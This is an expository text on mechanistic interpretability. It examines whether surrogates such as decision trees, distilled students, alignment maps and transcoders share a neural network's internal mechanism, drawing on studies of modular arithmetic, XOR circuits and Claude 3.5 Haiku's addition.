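The loan auditor might hope that a decision tree would explain the network if it matched the network's outputs on every possible input. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to build such a tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero.

The construction works because such a network is a linear function of its input once we know which neurons have positive sums. The tree checks whether each neuron's sum is positive, one neuron at a time, using a condition on the original input. Each leaf holds the linear function for one pattern of results.

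Aytekin trained a network with five neurons to approximate y = x² and converted it into a tree with 16 leaves. Many of the branches were impossible, such as one for numbers below −1.16 but not below 0.32. Removing these branches left five leaves. For x = 2, the tree tests whether x is below −1.16 (no), below 0.32 (no) and above 1 (yes), then returns 3.47 × 2 − 2.83 = 4.11, the same output as the network.

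The tree supports conclusions about the network's outputs. Aytekin infers from the tree's uneven thresholds that the network did not learn the symmetry of x², and from its outermost leaves that the network becomes inaccurate far from zero. At x = 5, for instance, the formula gives 14.5 instead of 25. The full tree also shows which neurons are active for a given input, but it doesn't reproduce how one neuron's activation affects the next.

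A network with two neurons in a row makes this clear. Let

a = max(0, x − 1), b = max(0, a − 2), output = b.

The equivalent tree tests whether x is above 1 and then whether it is above 3. It returns x − 3 if both are true, and 0 otherwise. For x = 2, the network and the tree both return 0. If we then replace a with its value from a run on x = 6, which is 5, the network's output rises to 3. The tree's natural counterpart to a is the result of its first test, which is true for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing and the tree still returns 0. The network's b depends on x only through a, whereas each of the tree's tests uses x directly.

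The tree and the network also do different amounts of computation. By Aytekin's count, the reduced tree for x² needs an average of 2.6 comparisons and 2 additions or multiplications per input, while the network needs 4 comparisons and 16 additions or multiplications.

An exact tree is also usually too large for a person to read. If a network's first layer has 64 neurons, the tree starts with at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion, before anyone removes the impossible ones. If the neurons have a smooth activation function, the number of branches is infinite.

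### A student and its teacher

A distilled student is more likely than a tree to share the network's mechanism. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with its student DistilGPT2, which has six layers and 82 million parameters. DistilGPT2 learned from GPT-2's outputs and from ordinary text.

The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct next number minus its score for the last number already given. They then looked for each model's circuit, meaning the components that contribute most to its performance on the task. They tested MLP layers and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). They disabled each component by replacing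 its activations with averages from corrupted prompts, and kept it in the circuit if the logit difference fell by at least 20%.

Disabling everything outside each model's circuit reduced the logit difference by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Disabling the circuit instead made it negative in both models, so the circuits account for most of the behaviour.

Both circuits contain a head that detects the numbers, one that moves information about them to the end of the text, and one that helps find the next number. Only the teacher has a head that detects repeated items. The table shows how much the logit difference changed when Haskins and Adams disabled each head.

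| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| detects repeated items | −28% | no such head |
| detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| moves them to the end | −42% | −73% |
| finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

The clearest merging in this pair involved MLP layers rather than heads. One MLP layer in the student resembles two in the teacher that both help compute the next number. Another MLP layer in the teacher pushes the teacher towards the wrong answer, and the student has nothing similar.

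The teacher and student share a mechanism if we describe it as detecting the numbers, moving them and finding the next one, but not if we describe it component by component. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer components and lacks backups. The percentages exaggerate this contrast because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. Disabling the head that moves the numbers lowers the logit difference by about 2.5 units in the teacher and about 2.7 in the student. Disabling the head that detects them still affects the student much more, with a drop of 3.3 units compared with 2.0 in the teacher.

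The student's outputs in this experiment differ from the teacher's, so it doesn't show that models with equal outputs can have different mechanisms. The teacher's logit difference is 6.11, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last one given. The student's is 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely. When the sequence uses words such as "four" instead of digits, the student gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Some of the internal differences may explain why the student does worse. The study does show that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can lack much of the teacher's mechanism.

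Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the analysis on BERT, which reads text in both directions, and its student DistilBERT. The head that detects repeated items was again missing from the student. Disabling the head that detects numbers reduced the teacher's logit difference by 7% and the student's by 100%. Layers with similar activations can also play different causal roles. The activations of the two models' final MLP layers had a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum, yet disabling that layer reduced the logit difference by 77% in the teacher but only 5% in the student.

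Their largest pair was Llama-3.1-8B, the teacher, and a student with half as many layers. The models were too large for them to compare full circuits. Disabling a single component lowered the teacher's performance by 0.8% on average and the student's by 2.2%. The student's developers made it by deleting layers from the teacher and then distilling, so the two may be similar partly because the student started with some of the teacher's weights.

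Haskins and Adams also argue that similar performance is a poor guide to similar internals. Their score, which combines the similarity of matched components with how much each one matters, is 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair, even though the BERT models' logit differences are closer together (0.88 apart, compared with 2.20). But the BERT models are much weaker at this task. On the same examples, GPT-2's student lost about a third of its teacher's logit difference, while BERT's student lost all of it. Relative to the teachers' performance, the BERT pair has less similar outputs as well as less similar internals, so this comparison does not support the argument very well.

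### Clocks, pizzas and levels of description

Small networks that do arithmetic are a cleaner test because they can get essentially every answer right. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which could not adapt to the input. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, but they used the circles differently.

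The network with ordinary attention uses what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Adding the angles requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible.

The network with constant attention uses the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is 0.26 of a radius from the centre, in the direction of 15°. For 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, it is 0.71 of a radius from the centre in the same direction. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the circle into slices like a pizza. The network can find the answer from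 the line the midpoint is on.

Let w be the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle. The scores that the algorithms give to a candidate answer c for the sum of a and b are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are, and shrinks to zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour face, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the sums are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The network reduces this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

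Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by restricting the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. An observer could tell the two algorithms apart from the scores without looking inside either network, but not from the final answers alone. Other networks in the study used more complicated procedures, or several at once.

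These results seemed to count against the universality hypothesis, since a small change in design led to a different algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number below 91.

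According to McCracken and colleagues, networks learn an approximate version. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the numbers at a particular frequency, so it is active for answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different sets of answers, and the correct answer is the one that best fits all the sets. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they find this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that networks trained on modular addition tend to develop a common structure in their output scores, though it covers only this task.

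The two accounts are compatible. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search method that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits compute the same features in very different ways. Which description is more useful depends on the question. The common algorithm explains why several frequencies are enough, but the finer description is needed to explain what happens when a network loses all but one of its circles. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

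Two networks that add correctly can always be described coarsely enough to share a mechanism, because both "add the numbers". But that description only establishes that their outputs match, which is black-box isomorphism. Anyone who claims that a surrogate shares a network's mechanism therefore has to specify which intermediate steps the two have in common.

### Maps that do too much

Even a claim with stated steps may be empty if the alignment map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with unrestricted maps, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for the task. Their theorem assumes that:

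- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the conditions on layers.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a map can compute the algorithm itself. If a layer's state identifies the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and output the algorithm's variables even if the network never computed them. When an experimenter changes one of these variables, the map can compute the algorithm's new output and return a network state that leads to it, so every swap succeeds.

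The crossed algorithm could not be aligned with the bit network because that network discards whether p and q are both 0 or both 1. An engineer could add neurons that carry p, q, r and s through every layer without affecting the output. The network would still never compare p with r, but a complicated enough map could then align it with the crossed algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The task was to name the recipient. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights. On the pairs task with numerical inputs, a flexible map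 reached over 80% with an untrained network.

This is a serious problem for the definition, because a perfect score on an untrained model cannot show that the model uses the algorithm. The main reply is to limit the maps, as distributed alignment search does by allowing only rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout.

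But a restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. A linear test could then miss a mechanism that the network uses. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues favour the linear restriction where there is reason to think it fits, but say they cannot formally justify their intuition that it fits here.

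Even a perfect score with a rotation can mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a rotation with 100% accuracy for an algorithm that has a variable for whether one word implies the other. But the aligned state encoded the identities of the two words separately rather than the relation between them. In the network trained on the pairs task, by contrast, they could not split the state for "these two are equal" into states for the two objects.

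Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. This suggests the map had memorised facts about particular names rather than found a general variable. The test helps but isn't decisive, because in their other experiments flexible maps did work on new examples of the same kind.

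Even with Palumbo and colleagues' stricter checks, researchers need to limit the functions they choose to translate between the network's states and the algorithm's, because a powerful enough function could again perform the algorithm's computation itself.

The same danger arises if a researcher looks inside the loan network for the tree's test of whether income is above $40,000. A flexible map could calculate the answer from any layer that preserves the applicant's income, even if the network never uses that threshold. The evidence would be much stronger if a simple map, fitted on some applicants, predicted the effects of swaps on quite different applicants, and if the same kind of map failed on an untrained copy of the network.

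## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

Even if a simple alignment map links the loan auditor's tree to the network, a different tree might pass the same tests. The auditor could then say that the first tree fits the evidence, but not that it is the right account. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

### Two unknowns and one product

Suppose a sealed amplifier has two stages. One multiplies the incoming signal by a, and the next multiplies the result by b, so that

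output = a × b × input + noise.

An amplifier has two stages, which multiply a signal by a and then by b. An engineer measures many inputs and outputs and finds that the amplifier multiplies signals by 6. The values of a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. More of these measurements would give a more precise value for the product ab, but they could not determine a or b. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would give the data different probabilities, so ab is identifiable here, but a and b are not.

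Whether the engineer can determine a and b depends on the evidence and the assumptions. If the engineer can open the case and measure the signal between the stages, that is enough to find both. If the engineer instead knows that the stages are identical and do not invert the signal, each must multiply it by √6, or about 2.45.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, applies the idea of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. If the standard is matching a sorting program's outputs, bubble sort and merge sort both meet it, so neither is identifiable. A stricter standard, or an assumption about what the program contains, might leave only one explanation.

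### When outputs do reveal the inside

Outputs reveal a great deal about linear systems, in which each quantity is a weighted sum of earlier quantities and inputs. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman proved in the 1960s that such a system's outputs fix its smallest internal description, up to a change of coordinates. For example, one system with input u might follow the rules

new p = 0.5p + u, new q = 0.2q + u, output = p + q,

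and another the rules

new s = 0.35s + 0.15d + 2u, new d = 0.15s + 0.35d, output = s.

If both systems start at zero and receive an input of 1 followed by zeros, both output 2, 0.7, 0.29 and so on. Their outputs always match because s = p + q and d = p − q turn one set of rules into the other. An investigator could work out from the outputs that the system needs at least two internal quantities, and that the effect of an input fades as a mixture of two rates. But the investigator could not tell whether two quantities fade separately or feed into each other. A larger system with extra quantities that never affect the output could also produce the same outputs.

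The results can be stronger for neural networks, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, and most changes of coordinates would disturb this. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) studies networks that use the smooth S-shaped function tanh. It proves that someone who knew such a network's output for every possible input could work out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the weights. The only remaining ambiguity is that the neurons in a layer can be reordered, and the signs of all the weights and constants attached to a neuron can be reversed together. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel) gives a short version of the proof.

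The theorem requires conditions that nearly all networks meet, such as having no zero weights and no two neurons in a layer with constants of the same size. Fefferman and Markel show why some conditions are necessary. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and the same constant, they always have the same activation, so the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. As with the amplifier, the data determine only a combination of two numbers, not each one.

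Networks that replace negative sums with zero, called ReLU networks, have a different freedom. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes nothing:

2 × max(0, 3x − 3) = 1 × max(0, 6x − 6).

This is the same problem as with the amplifier, but it is fairly harmless here because either way the neuron becomes active at x = 1 and makes the same contribution to the next layer.

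In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that every ReLU network design whose layers never get wider from input to output, and whose hidden layers each have at least two neurons, includes a network whose function determines its weights, apart from reordering neurons and rescaling weights. Their comparison excludes a negligible set of degenerate networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extend the result, without this exclusion, to every design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer.

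These theorems show that identifiable networks exist, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that have no redundant neurons but whose weights can still vary, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. They add that researchers have only started to classify the ways a transformer's weights can vary without changing its function.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into a working method. They query a network along straight lines through input space and look for points where the output's slope changes, because some neuron switches on or off at each one. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface, whose equation gives the neuron's weights up to scale. A deeper neuron's surface bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's surface, and the size of the bend gives the weight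 between the two neurons.

In experiments on small networks, the method recovered the first layer very accurately, including in networks trained to read handwritten digits. It also recovered most of the second layer in networks with two hidden layers. No method of this kind can recover some weights. If a neuron is active only when an earlier neuron is inactive, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't change the output.

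### Why the theorems do not help a decision tree

The theorems compare networks of the same kind, so they do not apply to a decision tree, even Aytekin's, which matches a network on every input but takes different steps. Someone with that tree could still query it by Rolnick and Körding's method and, in favourable cases, recover the network's weights, because the tree and the network compute the same function. But they would need to know already that the target was a ReLU network.

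The theorems also require exact agreement over a whole region of inputs, but people fit surrogates to a finite set of inputs. *Flat oceans* (2026) cites work by Stock and Gribonval that partly closes this gap. Under certain conditions, a ReLU network's outputs on finitely many inputs determine its weights up to rescaling, but only among nearby weights. A network with very different weights might still produce the same outputs on those inputs.

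Close agreement is not enough either. The function

1000 × max(0, x) − 1000 × max(0, x − 0.00001)

never exceeds 0.01, so its outputs are nearly the same as those of a network whose weights are all zero. Phuong and Lampert treat it as a separate question whether networks with similar functions have similar weights.

A distilled student with the same design as its teacher would come closest to meeting the conditions, but most students are smaller than their teachers and match them only approximately.

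Even after recovering all the weights, the auditor would still need a short description of what they do, and there may be many.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tried to count the mechanisms that fit the evidence. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers had access to all its weights and activations, and it was small enough for them to check every part.

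They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest of the network. They then labeled each neuron in those circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every set of labels consistent with the activations. Second, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and kept every alignment with the network's neurons that passed all the interchange interventions.

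| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| valid interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| valid interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| perfect alignments with the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms aligned perfectly, and each did so in several places.

Another XOR network in the paper shows where some of these interpretations come from. One neuron's activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one of them was 1, and lowest when both were. A logic gate has only two values, so labeling the neuron as a gate means merging two of the three levels. The neuron stands for "neither input is 1" if the cutoff is 0.321, and for "the inputs are not both 1" if it is −0.003. A second neuron in the same layer had the same pattern, so the two could exchange roles, and the circuit containing them had 24 valid interpretations.

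The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations. The researchers would not have had to choose between those two labels if they had let a neuron stand for the number of inputs that are 1. Some of the aligned algorithms are also closely related. In the same network, "at least one, and not both" and "neither both nor none" aligned with the same neurons and differ only in which states count as true.

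But the ambiguity remains even when we discount such cases. The step "at least one input is 1" could be located in either of two neurons, and the tests cannot determine which. The paper counts the two locations as incompatible explanations because they give different causal paths from input to output.

Larger networks had many more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce them further. A network that has to learn more tasks may have less redundancy, but nobody knows how far this offsets the effect of size in a large model.

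The researchers also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone.

An engineer can open the amplifier and measure a and b directly. Examining the inside of the XOR network does not settle how to explain it, because an explanation is a short summary of many numbers, and several summaries can pass the same test.

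A stricter test would exclude some of these explanations. The circuit test checks only that a circuit works alone, so a circuit can pass even if it omits parts the full network also uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify whatever it leaves out, but they do not show that only one explanation would pass.

### Different circuits for the same task

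A more recent study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), seems from its title to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested whether language models use different mechanisms for common and rare words, using five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in the text. They were given five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, so the correct continuation was the target.

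The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they drew three sets of prompts and ran an automated circuit search on each, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes a connection between two components if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

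The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared only 37% of the connections that appeared in either, but two from the same band shared only 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on new prompts rather than from changing the band.

The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the additions' own band. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model.

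To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to answer from a memorised table. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLP layers damaged only the memory. The circuit tests gave a very different result for these models:

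| | Copying, by word frequency | Task with two rules |
|---|---|---|
| overlap of circuits for the same condition | 39% to 80% | 79% |
| overlap of circuits for different conditions | 37% to 76% | 21% |
| share of the gain that carries over to other conditions | 81% to 97% | none |

A smaller test on verb agreement, in which the models chose between "is" and "are", also found different circuits whose extra connections helped across bands.

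This is good evidence that the models do not have a separate mechanism for rare words, but weaker evidence that they have only one mechanism for copying. If a model had two independent routes that both worked for all words, the search might keep different parts of them on different runs, and the added connections would still help in every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with several independent pathways but do not establish them. However, the heads known to perform copying are concentrated in the connections that all conditions share, which favours a common core.

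They also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band. But the swaps worked best at late layers, where a model may already have found the answer. The swaps show that the models store the answer in a similar form for common and rare words, and are weaker evidence of how the models found it.

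The two studies are compatible and differ mainly in what they count as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat two circuits that do the same job through different connections as incompatible explanations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat them as variants of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues still present their result as evidence that the non-uniqueness of circuits persists beyond toy networks, and warn against treating a single circuit as the mechanism. They also did not count the possible interpretations of each circuit, which supplied most of the explanations of the XOR network. As with the clock and pizza networks, a coarse description may be identifiable when a finer one is not.

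### The argument from simplicity

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Someone could defend a surrogate in the same way. Training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions, so if a simple surrogate matches a network's outputs, it is probably what the network learned, since a complicated mechanism would produce exactly the same outputs only by coincidence.

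There is good support for the claim about functions. A single neuron shows one reason for it. Let the neuron have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and let it output 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other eleven each compute a different function, such as AND or OR. Someone who picks a setting at random will therefore get a neuron that ignores its inputs 59% of the time. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that larger networks with random weights are also strongly biased towards simple functions. Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2019 that networks in training first learn roughly what a linear model could, and add complexity later.

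This helps with predictions. A machine that agrees with the parity machine on every short string might be a counter that sticks at 999, but it is sensible to expect the simpler behaviour unless there is some sign otherwise. That expectation can still be wrong, as it was for the simplified bracket models that matched their originals only on familiar patterns.

The argument wrongly infers a simple implementation from a simple function. The neuron is likely to output a constant 0 because twelve settings produce that function. Only one of the twelve, arguably the simplest, has all three numbers at zero. If all settings are equally likely, someone who sees a constant 0 and infers the simplest implementation will be right one time in twelve. When many settings compute the same function, observing it gives less evidence about which setting is present.

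Trained networks often contain parts that a simpler implementation would omit, although real training does not choose settings at random and could favour simple implementations for other reasons, such as the penalty many training procedures place on large weights. GPT-2 has backup components for continuing number sequences, and its distilled student lacks them. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier findings that when researchers disable an important attention head in a language model, other heads often increase their contribution to compensate. A surrogate without backups would be simpler than such a model but would wrongly predict the effect of disabling a head.

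The meaning of "simplest" is also unclear. Bubble sort takes fewer lines of code than merge sort but more comparisons on a long list. An investigator who preferred the shortest program would choose bubble sort even when the target was merge sort. In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor the number of components singled out one explanation. They ask whether anyone should dismiss a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

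People keep surrogates such as decision trees small so that others can read them, however complex the network is. The simplicity of a tree with 15 questions is therefore no evidence that the network is simple.

### When one explanation among many is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful, and that people should judge it by whether it helps them predict or control a system. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

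In the amplifier example, the reply holds only as long as the stages aren't altered. An engineer who wants to predict the output can assume that the stages multiply by 2 and 3, even if they really multiply by 1 and 6, because the product is the same. But the two explanations give different predictions if the engineer replaces the last stage with a wire that passes the signal on unchanged. The amplifier will then double its input if the first stage multiplies by 2, but do nothing if it multiplies by 1.

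Researchers therefore don't need a unique explanation when all the explanations that fit the evidence lead to the same answer to their question. Any of the 85 circuits will predict the XOR network's output on ordinary inputs. If an alignment passes every interchange test, a researcher can use it to steer the output with the swaps that were tested, even if another alignment also passes.

Explanations that predict the same outputs are more likely to differ on how to repair the network. Suppose a developer wants to remove an unwanted behaviour and finds a circuit that produces it. If a second circuit can also produce it, disabling the first may change little. The developer needs to know about every such circuit, and finding one that can produce the behaviour alone does not show whether there are others. Predicting what a network will do after damage or further training requires the same knowledge.

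The loan auditor can fit many trees that match the network about equally well and compare them on a particular question. If they all predict that an applicant with a higher income would get the loan, the auditor has some reason to rely on that prediction, though the network could still differ from all of them. If some of the trees use race and others use a feature that nearly always accompanies it, the auditor cannot tell from them whether the network uses race.

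## Surrogates fitted layer by layer

Decision trees are fitted to a network's outputs, not its internal computations, so comparing many trees cannot show which of them works like the network. Researchers who can record a network's activations can fit a surrogate to those as well. The best-known method replaces the MLP layers of a language model with transcoders, each trained to reproduce what one layer does to each token. This constrains the surrogate's mechanism much more than matching the final output does, but two very small networks show that the mechanism can still differ from the original network's.

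### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder does the same job as an MLP layer with far more units, of which only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, call these units features. If x is the list of numbers that the MLP layer reads, the transcoder computes

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂z + b₂.

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in W₁ determines what it responds to, and its column in W₂ determines what it adds to the output. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over many tokens,

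‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the real layer's. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Suppose a transcoder could reproduce a layer's output exactly using three features, each with an activation of 1, or come within a distance of 0.5 using only one such feature. If λ is 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.3 and the rough one 0.35, so training favours the exact version. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 0.6 and 0.45, so training favours the rough one.

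Researchers lose some accuracy but get units that they can often name. Dunefsky and Chlenski's team inspected 50 random features from a transcoder for a 410-million-parameter model and found a recognisable pattern in 41 of them. One feature in a transcoder for GPT-2 responds most strongly to word endings such as "kowski" and "owsky", so it seems to detect Polish surnames.

Transcoders also make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. If the activation is 3 and the number is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the sum that determines whether the later one becomes active. With the original neurons, that number would change from one input to the next.

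### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum of contributions from the features at layer ℓ and all earlier layers. Training minimises the reconstruction error, added up over the layers, plus the penalty

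λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖w‖ × a),

where a is the feature's activation, w is the list of all its output weights for all the layers it writes to, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

Cross-layer transcoders write across layers because a language model often repeats a feature in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features at layer 1, making the result much easier to read.

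The researchers built the replacement model by substituting the transcoder's estimates for all the MLP outputs and leaving the attention layers unchanged. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. On tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, a test set that excluded the easy ones, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

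Later replacement models have scored much higher on other tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts came from the study's own memory tasks, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, and the resulting images were qualitatively the same as the original's but not identical.

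Transcoders can match each layer closely and still, when combined, produce outputs that differ from the original model's. Each transcoder is trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted, and these errors can build up. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders with an extra term that helps them work with the rest of the network. Without this term, the error in the internal activations stayed very low, but swapping in the transcoder layers changed the outputs more.

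### Why matching every layer should help

The two sorting programs show why it helps to fit a surrogate layer by layer. An investigator who required bubble sort and merge sort to have the same memory contents after each step would have rejected the match after bubble sort's first pass. Olah (2025) uses the same comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* and thinks such a requirement would probably force two sorting algorithms to be the same.

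A transcoder that predicts one layer's output from that layer's input in a single step can differ from the network only in how it computes that step. A distilled student can use any computation that produces the right answer.

But the training objective still treats each layer as a black box. The transcoder is trained on the layer's inputs and outputs, and the objective does not reward it for computing the output in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar objection to judging a cross-layer transcoder by its outputs, because this behavioural criterion cannot distinguish mechanisms that behave alike. The paper also compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that medical researchers study in place of a person.

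### Checking against the original

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat what they find in the replacement model as a hypothesis, and test it by intervening on the original. For example, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The replacement model has one path that works out the last digit, using a feature for "6 plus 9", and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6, the original model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as it should if the paths are separate. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but reversing the features for the second number's 9 produced 91, whereas 6 plus 6 would give 92.

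In another test, Anthropic asked the original model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing the features for Texas with ones for California made the model answer "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this is better evidence than a match in outputs, because the features belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misdescribed the computation, the predicted effect would usually not have appeared.

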